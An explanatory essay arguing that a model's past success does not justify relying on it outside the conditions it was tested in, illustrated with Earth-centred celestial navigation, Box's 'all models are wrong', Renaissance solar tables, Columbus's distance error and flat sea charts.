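# Why "it just needs to work" is an incomplete standard for models: celestial navigation and other useful but wrong models

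## What "it just needs to work" claims and leaves out

Celestial navigation is the practice of finding a ship's position from the Sun, Moon, planets and stars. It uses a model of the universe that astronomers gave up centuries ago, in which the Earth stands still and a vast hollow sphere, the celestial sphere, turns around it with every heavenly body on its inner surface. The navigator measures how high a few of these bodies are above the horizon, looks up their places on the sphere in a table, and works out the ship's position. The method gives the right position even though the model is false. *Navigational Astronomy*, a chapter of the US government's manual for navigators, asks the reader to imagine the sphere and calls it useful because only the relative positions and motions of the bodies matter. Astro Navigation Demystified's *Ptolemy's Geocentric Model*, a short online lesson, adds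 that the bodies are really at very different distances from the Earth, but that this doesn't affect the method because navigators use only the angles between them.

Cases like this one support the common standard that a model just needs to work. People also apply that standard to economic forecasts, medical treatments, and lately neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that the developers of these systems do not understand how they work. Whether the navigator's success is a reason to rely on such systems depends on what the standard claims.

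### The standard at its strongest

A model is a tool, and people judge a tool by its results. That test can be strict. Micronesian navigators picture their boat as standing still while the islands move past it. The method "stands the stern test of landfall", according to a Times Higher Education review of Edwin Hutchins's research on navigation, even though it sounds absurd to people used to charts. Few theories face a harder test, since a crew that misses the island may not come back.

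A truer model can also be a worse tool. A navigator who put the Sun at the centre would have to convert every position back into a direction seen from the Earth, only to get the same fix. This is one reason so much of Ptolemy's second-century astronomy was still standard in elementary celestial navigation when Guy Murchie, a flight instructor, wrote *Song of the Sky* (1954). The teaching page *Navigational Astronomy* goes further, arguing that there is nothing "wrong" about Ptolemy's astronomy if it has a valid use. It points out that people still mark out baseball fields with Euclid's geometry, although mathematicians now have others.

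Another, more practical argument for the standard is that people can check a model's results, while the causes behind them are often hidden or disputed. Someone who has to decide tonight can't wait for others to find the correct theory or agree on it, so they are better off using a rule that has worked a thousand times.

### A neighbour's car

Suppose a man has noticed that when his neighbour's car is in her drive, she is at home. His rule is a model, meaning a description, table, formula or trained network that people use to answer questions about some part of the world. When he sees the car and expects her to answer the bell, he is making a prediction. If she nearly always answers, the model is predictively adequate, which means it is accurate enough for his purpose in the cases he has tried.

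The mechanism is the parts and causes that produce what he observes. She drives to work, so the car leaves and returns when she does. The tested conditions are the ordinary weekdays on which he has checked his rule. A week when the car is at the repair shop is a novel condition, and the rule fails that week.

An intervention is an action that sets some part of a system to a value instead of only observing it. If the man has the car towed away, he has intervened on the drive, but his neighbour is still in her kitchen. Suppose he has the causes backwards and thinks she goes out because the car has gone. His model is then mechanistically wrong, meaning its account of the parts and causes is false. On every ordinary weekday, his predictions still match those of someone who knows the truth. They would differ only when the car was gone for some other reason, such as being towed or in the repair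 shop.

Acting on a model can create novel conditions. A burglar might use the same rule to choose empty houses. If the neighbour responds to the first break-in by taking the bus and leaving the car in the drive, the rule stops working.

### Box's remark and its setting

Defenders of the standard often quote the British statistician George Box: "All models are wrong, but some are useful." Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, traced the wording in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (SAS, 2025). Box's 1976 paper "Science and Statistics" has only the first half. The whole sentence appears as a section heading in a paper Box gave at a conference in April 1978 and published in 1979. It appears again in a 1987 textbook he wrote with Norman Draper.

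In 1976 Box drew two lessons from the fact that all models are wrong. Scientists cannot reach a correct model by adding more detail, so they should look for an economical one. They must also be alert to "what is importantly wrong", a lesson that people who quote him tend to leave out. His examples were the straight line and the normal distribution (the bell curve). Neither exists in nature, but statisticians who assume them still get results that match the world closely enough to use.

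Box's experience came partly from chemical plants. Little, in *Revisiting 'All Models are wrong, some are useful'*, describes the problem there, which was to improve the yield of a reaction by adjusting temperature and pressure. Box and colleagues fitted a polynomial to a modest number of trial runs. With *T* for temperature and *P* for pressure, such a formula looks like this:

yield ≈ *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*P* + *b*₃*T*² + *b*₄*P*² + *b*₅*TP*

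The *b*s are numbers the statistician estimates from the trial runs. The formula doesn't describe how molecules react, and it would certainly fail over a wide range of temperatures and pressures. But close to the trial runs, it was good enough for operators to work out which way to turn the controls. They could then run new trials at the new settings and fit a new polynomial, so Box's method kept them near their data. At each stage, the statistician also checked the residuals, the differences between predicted and actual values, for signs that the formula was missing something.

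The aphorism no longer includes that routine, which leaves two questions open. One is what the model is useful for. The polynomial that helps an operator raise the yield slightly is no guide to designing a different reactor. The philosopher Wendy Parker has since developed this point into a general view called adequacy for purpose, which judges a model by whether it serves a stated use, user and circumstance.

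The standard also leaves open how anyone would know in advance that a model will work. People usually judge whether a model is useful after they have used it. Another line attributed to Box, "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful", is closer to what a user needs to know, though Wicklin did not find it on the page that websites cite. Dropping the word "wrong" doesn't help much either. Gelman (2012), in *All Models are Right, Most are Useless*, printed the abstract of a 2009 talk in which Thad Tarpey did so. Tarpey argued that a model is only an approximation to an infinitely complex truth, and that it is useless if the approximation is poor or misleading. That seems fair, but the user still has to find out whether the approximation is poor for the next decision they face.

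### Three ways of being wrong

One has to know how to read a model before calling it wrong. In *Mirrors Without Warnings*, Frigg and Nguyen use this point to argue against taking scientific models literally. On a world map, Chicago and London might be 40 centimetres apart. The map's scale, one millimetre to ten miles, turns that into 4,000 miles, and a person who concludes that the cities are 40 centimetres apart has misread the map. A car's wing mirror is convex and makes the cars behind look smaller, and therefore further away, than they are, so manufacturers engrave a warning on it. Frigg and Nguyen use the word "key" for a rule that translates features of a model into claims about the world. Scientific models have keys too, but scientists seldom write them down, and students learn them by working with the models.

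Frigg and Nguyen argue against the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that science properly accepts some "felicitous falsehoods" and that truth is therefore not a condition of acceptance. Elgin's examples include a standard model in genetics that assumes an infinite population. Frigg and Nguyen answer that nobody who uses the model believes in infinite populations. With the right key for translating the model into claims about the world, "infinite" means large enough that random changes in gene frequency are negligible, which can be true of a real population.

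The same treatment suits the celestial sphere. Read with its proper key, it gives the directions of bodies as seen from the Earth, but not their distances or what is turning, so a navigator who reads it this way believes nothing false. This helps the defender of "it just needs to work", but writing a key takes knowledge. Frigg and Nguyen mention engineers who drag a model ship through a tank to learn what resistance the full-sized ship will meet. The resistance does not scale up in proportion, since the water's viscosity affects small objects more, and the engineers had to study this thoroughly before they could convert one figure into the other.

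A model can be wrong in three different ways. In the mildest, its picture of the world is false, but the false parts don't affect the answer. Doubling the radius of the celestial sphere doesn't change the direction of any star, so the ship's calculated position stays the same and there is no error to estimate. This follows from geometry, so it holds even on nights when nobody has tried the method.

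A model can also be an approximation with a known error. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period, 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the length and *g* the strength of gravity, ignores friction and air and assumes a very small swing. Physicists can calculate the error from the last assumption. The true period is longer by a fraction of about θ²/16, where θ is the angle of swing to either side in radians. This is roughly 0.2 percent at 10 degrees and about 3 percent at 40 degrees. A clockmaker can use these figures to decide whether the formula is accurate enough. Frigg and Nguyen discuss a proposal by Michael Strevens that fits such cases. He suggests that setting a factor to zero in a model be read as a claim that the factor makes no difference within a certain range. For example, Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, follows from assuming that the gas particles do not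 interact. On Strevens's reading, the assumption means that interactions make no difference to this relation as long as the container is large enough.

The remaining condition is that the model is wrong about causes, like the man who thinks his neighbour goes out because the car is gone. In this case, no formula gives the size of the error. The model's predictions can be correct in every case tried and still be completely wrong the first time someone intervenes.

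One model can fall under different headings depending on what people use it for. The celestial sphere gives a false explanation of why the stars rise and set, which is harmless at sea only because navigators don't use it to explain that. During the solar eclipse of 1919, Arthur Eddington and colleagues tested Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's by measuring how far the Sun bends starlight. Newton's theory predicted the wrong amount of bending, but Science News' *Eclipses show wrong physics can give right results* recounts that it was good enough to predict where the eclipse would be visible. Someone who saw only that successful prediction could not have learned from it which of the theory's other predictions to trust.

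### The argument against relying on success alone

The case against the standard runs as follows.

1. People have seen the model succeed on the cases they have tried, and only on those.
2. Several different mechanisms could have given the same success on those cases.
3. A decision that relies on the model may go outside those cases, or may change the conditions that held in them.
4. So past success alone does not justify relying on the model there. Something further has to.

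If testers draw cases at random, success on those cases is evidence about the untried ones, and its strength depends on the number of trials. A fault that affects one input in a thousand will go undetected in 100 random trials about nine times in ten. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, takes the strict position that one should never assume a model's average loss (its error score) is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. After 3,000 random trials without a fault, however, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about one in a thousand. But this calculation covers only inputs that arrive in the same way as the trials did, so it doesn't help someone who is about to leave the tested conditions.

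Different mechanisms can share a record of success partly because different formulas can fit the same measurements. Suppose *y* was 1, 2 and 3 when *x* was 1, 2 and 3. The rule *y* = *x* fits, and so does *y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), because the added part is zero at all three values. At *x* = 4, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 10. If a fourth measurement gave 4, it would rule out the second rule, but multiplying the added part by (*x* − 4) would produce another rule that fits all four measurements.

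An opponent can fairly reply that the long rule is contrived and not worth worrying about. If a model has succeeded on many varied and surprising cases, the remaining rivals may all be far-fetched. Astronomers and philosophers have long disagreed about how strong this reply is, and it is probably the most serious point of dispute in the argument. Some rivals also don't matter here, because the argument needs accounts that agree on the cases tried and differ on others. A still boat with moving islands and a moving boat with still islands give the same relative motion on every voyage. Hutchins explains this by saying that many different representations can satisfy the constraints of the navigation task.

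Only some decisions take a model outside the conditions in which it was tested. A navigator's choice of course does not move the stars, so the argument barely applies to celestial navigation, the practice that gave the standard its appeal. It does apply to the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in 2018. According to the writer Brian Christian, whose account Little passes on, the data behind the car's model included pedestrians and cyclists but not people walking bicycles, as the woman was. Christian worries that people have given such models "the power to enforce the limits of their understanding on the world."

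A record of success doesn't show where a model will stop working. This is a problem for anyone who defends "it just needs to work" by saying that models should be kept inside their tested conditions. Developers who had both pedestrians and cyclists in their data could easily have thought it covered everyone the model would meet on the street.

The conclusion is that a model's past success alone cannot justify relying on it in new conditions. One objection is that this would rule out science too, because all knowledge of mechanisms rests on past observation. But the conclusion applies only to someone who has nothing but the model's own record. Someone who understands why a pendulum keeps time also has evidence about gravity from falling stones and orbiting planets, and that evidence can apply to conditions in which the clock has never been tested. The argument does not require a full account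 of the mechanism in every case. Geometry is enough for the stars on their sphere, and an error formula is enough for the pendulum. Box's operators had neither, and they managed by changing the settings a little at a time and measuring again.

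## Fixing a ship's position with an Earth-centred sky

The celestial sphere has a grid like the one on a globe. Its equator lies directly above the Earth's equator, and its poles lie above the Earth's poles. A body's declination is its angle north or south of the celestial equator and corresponds to latitude. Sail Away's *Terms and Conventions*, a web page for sailors, describes the Greenwich hour angle as the navigator's equivalent of longitude. It runs westward from the Greenwich meridian and grows by about 15 degrees an hour as the sky turns.

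At any moment, each celestial body is directly above one point on the Earth, called its geographical position. An observer there sees the body at the zenith, the point straight overhead, and observers further away see it lower in the sky. Altitude is the body's angle above the horizon, and zenith distance is 90° minus the altitude. The method works because the zenith distance equals the distance from the ship to the geographical position, measured as an angle at the Earth's centre. The two are equal because light from a very distant body arrives along parallel lines everywhere on the Earth, and a ship that sails one degree around the Earth tilts its horizon by one degree. A nautical mile, about 1.85 kilometres, is one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) around the Earth, so the zenith distance in arcminutes is also the distance in nautical miles.

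One altitude puts the ship somewhere on a circle around the body's geographical position. A second body gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two points where the circles cross. At local noon the Sun alone gives the latitude, because it is then due south or due north of the ship.

Suppose a navigator measures the altitude of the Sun when it is due south, at its highest point, and gets 48°30′ after correcting for the height of the deck, the bending of light in the air and the width of the Sun's disc. The almanac gives the Sun's declination that day as 12°00′ N.

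zenith distance = 90° − 48°30′ = 41°30′

latitude = 41°30′ + 12°00′ = 53°30′ N

The Sun is directly above a point 12 degrees north of the equator, and the ship is 41°30′, or 2,490 nautical miles, due north of that point. If the almanac had given 12°01′ instead, the calculated latitude would be one mile further north. An error of one arcminute in the measured altitude also shifts the latitude by one mile.

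### Where the declinations came from

Sailors in northern waters could get their latitude from the Pole Star, whose height above the horizon is roughly the ship's latitude. South of the equator the Pole Star is below the horizon, so the crews who explored those waters needed the Sun and a table of its declination for every day of the year. *Evolución de la teoría geocéntrica del movimiento del Sol y su uso* (Portilla, 2023) traces the figures that Ferdinand Magellan's pilots used on the first voyage around the world (1519–1522) to a theory of the Sun that Hipparchus began in the second century BC and Ptolemy wrote down about two and a half centuries later.

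The theory starts from the unequal lengths of the seasons. Hipparchus found that the Sun took 94.5 days to go from the spring equinox to the summer solstice, but 92.5 days from there to the autumn equinox. If it moved at a steady speed around a circle with the Earth at the centre, the two times would be equal. He kept the circle and the steady speed but moved the Earth away from the centre.

The two season lengths are enough to work out how far. At its average speed of 0.9856 degrees a day, the Sun covers 93.14° of its circle in the first season and 91.17° in the second. The total is 184.31°, or 4.31° more than half a circle, so the line through the Earth that joins the two equinoxes misses the centre by sin 2.16°, or 0.0377 of the radius. The first arc is also 1.97° longer than the second, so the line through the Earth at right angles to the first misses the centre by sin 0.99°, or 0.0173.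 Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance from the Earth to the centre:

√(0.0377² + 0.0173²) ≈ 0.0415

This is about 1/24 of the radius, the figure Ptolemy used. The same numbers place the Sun's apogee, its furthest point from the Earth, about 24.5 degrees before the summer solstice.

To find a declination, the astronomer first works out where the Sun would appear from the centre of its circle. This is easy because that angle grows steadily with time. The second step corrects for the Earth's being off the centre. If γ is the Sun's angle from apogee as seen from the centre, and *e* is the Earth's distance from the centre as a fraction of the radius, the correction μ is given by

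tan μ = *e* sin γ / (1 + *e* cos γ)

Subtracting μ from γ and adding the longitude of the apogee gives the Sun's longitude, its position along the ecliptic, which is the path it follows around the sky in a year. The last step uses the obliquity, the tilt of that path to the celestial equator:

sin(declination) = sin(obliquity) × sin(longitude)

The declination in the noon sight above can be worked out with *e* = 0.0378, the apogee at 93° and an obliquity of 23°33′, all close to late medieval values. If the Sun would appear from the centre at longitude 29°28′ on a certain April day, the correction moves it forward by 1°54′, to 31°22′. The sine of the declination is the sine of 23°33′ (0.3995) times the sine of 31°22′ (0.5205), or 0.2080, so the declination is 12°00′ N.

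Astronomers revised the numbers many times over the next thirteen centuries but hardly changed the theory. In ninth-century Baghdad and Damascus, they made new observations of the Sun and cut *e* from 0.0417 to 0.0346. In Toledo around 1272, astronomers working for Alfonso X of Castile compiled the Alfonsine Tables, which used 0.0378. A version of these tables had reached the University of Salamanca by about 1460, and Abraham Zacuto, the leading astronomer to come out of the work there, wrote his *Almanach Perpetuum* in 1478. Portilla concludes that Magellan's declinations came from Zacuto's almanac or a slightly altered table derived from it. The evidence is the log of Francisco Albo, one of the pilots, whose entries for June 1522 imply that the Sun's greatest declination was 23°33′, the same as Zacuto's maximum.

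### How wrong the tables were

The true obliquity at the end of the fifteenth century was 23°30′. A table with a maximum of 23°33′ therefore gave ships' positions an error of three miles at the solstices, and less at other times of the year.

The Alfonsine value of *e* could cause a larger error. Around 1500 the best value for an off-centre circle was about 0.034. Using 0.0378 instead moves the Sun by up to 14 arcminutes in longitude. The effect on declination is greatest near the equinoxes, when each arcminute of longitude changes the declination by about 0.4 arcminutes, so this mistake alone could put a ship's position off by five to six miles.

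Reusing old tables added another error. Zacuto listed the Sun's longitude for every day from 1473 to 1476 and told readers to use the same four tables in later years, adding 1′46″ for each four-year cycle because four calendar years were slightly longer than four solar years. Finding a declination in Zacuto's almanac took three tables and usually some interpolation, so in the early sixteenth century other authors printed declinations directly, in four-year sets. According to Portilla, these authors saw no need to say which years their tables were valid for. A pilot therefore could not tell from the printed page how old the figures were. Near the equinoxes, such a table drifts by about 0.7 arcminutes every cycle, which adds up to an error of nine miles after fifty years.

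All these errors were much smaller than those made by the people taking the sights. Albo recorded the altitude, declination and latitude for 158 noon sights. He gave almost all the altitudes in whole degrees, and the rest no more finely than a quarter of a degree. Rounding to the nearest degree can by itself misplace a ship by 30 miles. Duarte Pacheco, a respected Portuguese cosmographer of the time, made errors of one to four degrees (60 to 240 miles) in latitudes taken from noon altitudes.

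The tables' predictions were therefore accurate enough for these sailors, but the sailors' success was a poor test of the astronomy. A pilot who measures to the nearest degree cannot tell a table that is accurate to one arcminute from one that is off by ten. Portilla is surprised that nobody in western Europe tried to refine the Sun's orbit in this period, and suggests that sailors' tolerance of large errors may be the reason. If so, the tables' mistakes stayed in use partly because the tables worked well enough at sea.

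Magellan's crew lost a day from their calendar by sailing west around the world, so by the end of the voyage Albo was using the Sun's declination for the wrong date. This made his declinations wrong by several arcminutes, an error unrelated to the theory of the Sun. Near an equinox, when the declination changes fastest, the error would have been about 24 arcminutes.

### Why the false parts drop out

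A single formula connects what the navigator measures with where the ship is. With *h* for altitude, φ for latitude, δ for declination and *H* for the angle between the ship's meridian and the body's, it reads:

sin *h* = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos *H*

The formula contains only angles, not the body's distance, its size or the cause of its motion. At noon *H* is zero, so the right-hand side reduces to cos(φ − δ). This gives the noon-sight rule that latitude equals zenith distance plus declination.

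The Earth's rotation affects the calculation only through *H*. *H* grows by 15 degrees whether the sky turns 15 degrees to the west or the ship's meridian turns 15 degrees to the east under a fixed sky. An observer who measures only *h* cannot tell which has happened, and doesn't need to know in order to fix the ship's position.

The yearly motion works in the same way. The direction from the Earth to the Sun is exactly opposite to the direction from the Sun to the Earth, so an astronomer can swap the two bodies, keep the same off-centre circle and get the same declination for every day of the year. Sailors went on using the old tables after Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543, and Portilla thinks this may have been because his theory was coolly received. But even an enthusiastic reception would have given them little reason to change, because moving the Sun to the centre doesn't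 make a declination more accurate unless someone also improves the numbers used to calculate it.

The circle is false too, because the Earth moves in an ellipse, at a speed that changes through the year. With the best value of *e*, however, the off-centre circle gives the Sun's longitude to within about 0.7 arcminutes of the ellipse, so the error in latitude is at most about 0.3 miles. But the same value of *e* that makes the directions this accurate makes the distances wrong. The Sun's distance varies by about 3.4 percent either side of the average in the theory, and by only 1.7 percent in reality. Ptolemy's theory of the Moon had the same kind of fault, but much larger. Neither fault could affect a noon sight, which doesn't use the Sun's distance or the Moon.

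### How circles can fit almost anything

The planets needed more than an off-centre circle, because from time to time they appear to stop and go backwards. Greek astronomers dealt with this by adding an epicycle, a smaller circle whose centre travels around the larger one. An astronomer can add a third circle to the second, and so on. In modern notation, which treats a point on a plane as a complex number, the result is

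*z*(*t*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁e^(iω₁*t*) + *c*₂e^(iω₂*t*) + …

Each term after the first is a circle. The size of *c* is its radius and ω is the speed at which it turns.

If two circles have equal radii and turn in opposite directions at the same speed, the point moves back and forth along a straight line. If their radii differ, it traces an ellipse. For any path that repeats, an astronomer can choose speeds that are whole-number multiples of one basic speed. The sum of the circular motions is then a Fourier series, which can follow any smooth closed path as closely as desired. With *N* terms, it can pass exactly through *N* evenly spaced observations in a cycle.

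A good fit from a large number of circles is therefore no evidence that anything in the sky moves in circles when astronomers are free to keep adding them. Enough circles would fit planets moving on square paths just as well. Ptolemy's scheme, however, used only a few circles for each planet, so it could have failed to fit.

Some medieval astronomers used this freedom to model a motion that does not exist. They thought that the slow drift of the equinoxes against the stars sped up and slowed down, or even reversed. They called this trepidation and represented it with a point moving steadily around a small circle. The version of the Alfonsine Tables that spread through Europe combined a steady drift that took 49,000 years to complete with an oscillation that took 7,000. At the end of the sixteenth century Tycho Brahe concluded that there was no oscillation. Portilla points out that trepidation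 was the only really new idea to enter the solar theory in that time.

### Where the false picture costs miles

Astro Navigation Demystified assures readers that real distances do not matter, which is strictly true only for an observer at the centre of the sphere. A ship is on the Earth's surface, about 6,400 kilometres from the centre, so a nearby body appears in a slightly different direction than it would from the centre. This shift, called parallax, is greatest when the body is on the horizon, where the sine of the parallax angle is the Earth's radius divided by the body's distance, and it falls to zero when the body is directly overhead.

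| Body | Distance from the Earth | Parallax at the horizon | Largest error if the navigator ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 light years | 0.00003 arcseconds | about 1 millimetre |
| Sun | 150 million km | 0.15′ | 0.15 nautical miles |
| Venus at its closest | 40 million km | 0.5′ | 0.5 nautical miles |
| Moon | 384,000 km on average | 57′ | 57 nautical miles |

For the stars, then, nobody could notice the difference between the false sphere and the true sky, and for the Sun it hardly matters. For the Moon the sphere fails badly. Suppose a navigator measures the Moon at an altitude of 30 degrees. The shift at that height is about the horizontal parallax multiplied by the cosine of the altitude:

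57′ × cos 30° ≈ 49′

The Moon's altitude would be 30°49′ if measured from the centre of the Earth. A navigator who left out the correction would place the ship 49 miles too far from the point beneath the Moon.

The average of 57 arcminutes is not accurate enough for this correction either, because the Moon's distance changes during the month and its horizontal parallax ranges from about 54 to 61 arcminutes. The almanac therefore has to print a value for the time of the sight. *The Antikythera mechanism*, a paper on an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, lists parallax among the corrections that navigators once made when they measured the angle between the Moon and another body to find their longitude.

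Navigators who use the Moon this way partly give up the model of the celestial sphere. They place the Moon on the same sphere as the stars, then apply a parallax correction that is needed only because the Moon is much closer than the stars. Astronomers have measured the Moon's distance, so navigators know that the model is wrong here and by how much.

The Earth's motion around the Sun also shifts a star's apparent position, by up to 20.5 arcseconds during the year. The Earth travels at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so starlight seems to come from slightly further forward than it does, just as vertical rain seems to slant towards a person running through it. James Bradley discovered this effect, called aberration, in the 1720s. Ignoring it puts a ship's position off by up to about a third of a mile, which was too little to matter to Albo. Modern almanacs,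 however, give positions to a tenth of an arcminute, so their makers have to allow for the Earth's motion.

### Newcomb and Kuhn on a useful false scheme

Ptolemy had become a stock example of useful error well before computers. Simon Newcomb, the astronomer in charge of the American almanac, used the example in a talk to the US Naval Institute in January 1879 (*The Astronomical Ephemeris And The Nautical Almanac*). He said Ptolemy's theories were "founded on a radically false system" but predicted the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets well enough for the daily life of the ancients and for their astrologers. He did not include navigators, because he thought an almanac would have been no use to them until they had instruments for measuring altitudes.

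He also considered how accurate Ptolemy's tables would be if carried forward to 1879. The planets would be only a few degrees out of place and still easy to recognise. Most eclipses would come within a few hours of the predicted time, and conjunctions of planets within a few days.

Ptolemy's value for the length of the year was about six and a half minutes too long. By Newcomb's day the error had built up to nearly eight days, enough to put the Sun's declination wrong by about three degrees near an equinox. A navigator using an uncorrected table based on Ptolemy's year would misplace the ship by about 180 miles. Earth-centred tables stayed useful at sea because generations of astronomers kept observing the Sun and adjusting the numbers, much as Box's operators ran new trials at each new setting.

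In *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), the historian Thomas Kuhn remarked that most handbooks of navigation or surveying begin by assuming a small stationary Earth at the centre of a much larger rotating sphere of stars. Kuhn thought the scheme was still very successful if judged by its economy, since it sums up a huge number of observations in a picture that is easy to remember. People can use it for this without believing it. Kuhn treated separately what a scheme does for those who do believe it, who take it as a guide to things they have not yet observed. Navigators don't use the sphere for that kind of guidance. This makes it safe for them to use, but it also means we can infer little from their success about models that people do use in unfamiliar situations.

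### The theory behind today's almanac

*The Antikythera mechanism* explains that the Earth-centred positions in a modern almanac are a convenient transformation of data about bodies that move around the Sun.

Much of Newcomb's talk is about how astronomers learned to produce those data. Kepler's ellipses gave much better tables than any before, but the planets do not follow them exactly, because they also pull on one another. Newton's theory explained the deviations in general terms, and continental mathematicians later calculated them by writing each planet's position as a long series of terms in which the only remaining unknown was the time. An almanac maker could then put in any date and get the position. Astronomers still had to find seven quantities for each planet by observation, but Newcomb was sure that without the theory of gravitation nobody could make tables that would satisfy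 a modern astronomer.

Newcomb's own office had taken old tables for several planets and adjusted them until they matched recent observations. He called this "a makeshift" and compared it to correcting a ship's dead reckoning, the running estimate of position from speed and heading. He wanted tables that followed mathematically from their data, whether or not they agreed with observation, even though the navigators he supplied only wanted the right answer. If the calculation follows the theory correctly, a disagreement with the sky shows that something is missing from the theory or the data. An adjusted table hides the disagreement until the adjustment stops working.

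The American office's tables for Mercury drifted away from the planet's true position because the point of its orbit nearest the Sun was moving in a way they did not allow for. Urbain Le Verrier, who discovered this motion, had calculated that the pull of the other planets explained only part of it. In 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the rest, about 43 arcseconds a century, which is far too small to matter to a navigator.

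Today's almanac makers start from positions calculated by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The laboratory's programs follow the Sun, Moon and planets step by step under their mutual gravity, including Einstein's corrections, and its scientists fit the starting values to radar, laser and spacecraft measurements. The Earth moves in these calculations like every other planet. The almanac office puts the Earth at the centre only near the end, by subtracting its position from that of each body. It then allows for aberration and the time light takes to arrive, and converts the result into a Greenwich hour angle and a declination.

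The main weakness of celestial navigation as an argument for "it just needs to work" is that the modern navigator's Earth-centred table is accurate because the people who made it used a much better theory of what moves and why. If the table and the sky disagreed, those people would know where to look for the fault. To find a case in which the false theory also produced the numbers, one has to go back to pilots like Albo, who measured the Sun's altitude to the nearest degree.

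## Where seafaring models failed outside their tested conditions, 1492 to 1775

Besides the celestial sphere, pilots of Albo's time relied on figures for the size of the Earth, flat charts, and beliefs about where a compass needle points. Later sailors added tables of the Moon's motion. Each of these models predicted well enough for the voyages or tasks on which people first used it, but caused serious errors elsewhere. Only some of these failures bear on the argument about mechanism, because a wrong number or a flat picture of a round Earth is not a false account of causes.

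### Columbus and the distance to Japan

For most of the fifteenth century, a European pilot did not need to know the size of the Earth. The charts of the Mediterranean, called portolan charts, had no lines of latitude or longitude. *The Development of the Mariner's Chart* (Cotter, 1977) describes how mapmakers apparently drew them from sailors' accumulated experience of the compass directions and distances between stretches of coast. A pilot sailing from Genoa to Tunis could use the distance earlier pilots had reported without knowing the Earth's circumference. The Earth's size hardly mattered on the longer voyages down the African coast either, because a pilot who measured his latitude knew when he had reached the right parallel, whatever he believed about the number of miles in a degree.

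Christopher Columbus had to calculate the distance west from Europe to Asia because nobody had sailed the route and measured it. He multiplied the number of degrees of longitude between the Canary Islands and Japan by the length of each degree, and he got both figures wrong.

Columbus used a ninth-century Arab figure of 56⅔ miles for the length of a degree. In Arab miles of about 1,975 metres, this is 112 km, close to the true value of 111 km. But he confused the Arab mile with the Roman one, as LibreTexts' *Columbus Again* explains. The Roman mile was about 1,480 metres, so he calculated a degree of 84 km and an Earth a quarter too small. He also believed that Asia extended much further east than it does.

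According to Netchev's *Map of the World According to Christopher Columbus, c. 1490*, Columbus put Japan about 2,400 nautical miles (4,500 km) west of the Canaries. OUPblog gives nearly the same figure, 4,440 km. The true distance is about 10,600 nautical miles (19,600 km), more than four times as far.

The size of the Earth accounts for the smaller part of this error. At the latitude of the Canaries, about 28° N, a degree of longitude is 0.88 times as long as a degree at the equator. Columbus's 4,500 km therefore corresponds to about 61 degrees of longitude at 74 km each, and the true distance to about 200 degrees at 98 km each. His degrees were too short by a factor of 1.3, and he had too few of them by a factor of 3.3:

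1.3 × 3.3 ≈ 4.3

If Columbus had made only the first mistake, he would have put Japan about 3,200 nautical miles away, roughly the distance he sailed from the Canaries to the Bahamas in about five weeks. At that pace, reaching Japan would have taken about four months. The experts who advised Queen Isabella against the plan were right about the distance, and LibreTexts points out that they would have been vindicated if America had not been in the way.

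Columbus's landfall also shows how a single success can mislead. He found land within about 700 miles of where he expected Japan, and he called the people there Indians. Anyone who judged his model of the Earth by whether he reached land would have counted it a success, even though the model left out the Americas, where he had landed.

The fault here was a wrong number. It did no harm in coastal sailing because pilots did not use it, but it became decisive once someone planned to cross an unmeasured ocean. This case supports the warning about leaving tested conditions, although we can learn little about mechanism from it because the plan did not depend on any theory of causes. A better number, which Isabella's advisers already had, would have been enough to correct the plan.

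### Flat charts on a round Earth

From about 1500, Portuguese mapmakers began to add scales of latitude, and then of longitude, to their charts. This produced the plane chart, a grid of equal squares on which a degree of longitude is the same length everywhere. On the Earth, the meridians (the lines that run from pole to pole) get closer together towards the poles, so at latitude φ a degree of longitude is only 60 × cos φ nautical miles long. The plane chart therefore stretches east–west distances by the secant of the latitude, 1/cos φ. This factor is 1 at the equator, 1.22 at 35 degrees, 1.56 at 50 degrees and 2 at 60 degrees.

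Plane charts worked well in the Mediterranean, although by that formula they should already have been poor there, where the secant is between about 1.2 and 1.4. They worked because the sea lies in a fairly narrow band of latitude and because mapmakers drew its coasts from the distances that sailors reported. If a plane chart has the right east–west distances at 38° N, near the middle of the sea, they are wrong by only about 10 percent at 31° and 45°, close to the sea's southern and northern edges. Cotter writes that Portuguese explorers were not unduly affected either, as long as they stayed within about 35 degrees of the equator. Northern Europeans looking for a northern route to the Spice Islands suffered most.

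Suppose a ship at 50° N sails 600 nautical miles due west. Its change in longitude is:

on a plane chart: 600 / 60 = 10°

on the Earth: 600 / (60 × cos 50°) = 600 / 38.6 = 15.6°

A navigator who plots the ship 10 degrees to the west puts it about 215 miles east of its true position. If the chart shows the coasts at their correct longitudes, the ship will run into land that still appears to be 333 miles ahead.

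The plane chart's fault was partly hidden because nobody could measure longitude at sea, so few charts had coasts at their correct longitudes anyway. If a mapmaker placed a coast 10 degrees away because a ship had sailed 600 miles to reach it, the next ship to sail along the same parallel would find the coast where the chart showed it, because both navigators had made the same mistake. The chart would fail for a ship that approached along a different latitude. Captains also usually sailed north or south to the latitude of their destination and then followed that parallel until they sighted land, which kept them mostly to directions that a plane chart shows correctly.

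Sailors knew that the Earth is round, but they had more trouble with what follows from it. Cotter describes their puzzlement when mathematicians told them that two ships that start on the same parallel and both sail due north do not stay the same distance apart. Ships 600 miles apart at the equator will be only 300 miles apart at 60° N.

Portuguese sailors took their complaints to Pedro Nunes, a mathematician and the king's cosmographer. In 1537 he published an analysis of the plane chart's errors. He also showed that a ship on a constant compass course follows a curve, called a rhumb line, that spirals towards the pole unless the course is due north, south, east or west.

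Around 1556, the English scholar John Dee proposed a chart with the pole at its centre and the meridians spreading out from it like spokes. It showed the Arctic more accurately than a grid of squares but was hard to use, because a constant course appeared as a spiral, so navigators could not simply draw it with a ruler and measure its angle.

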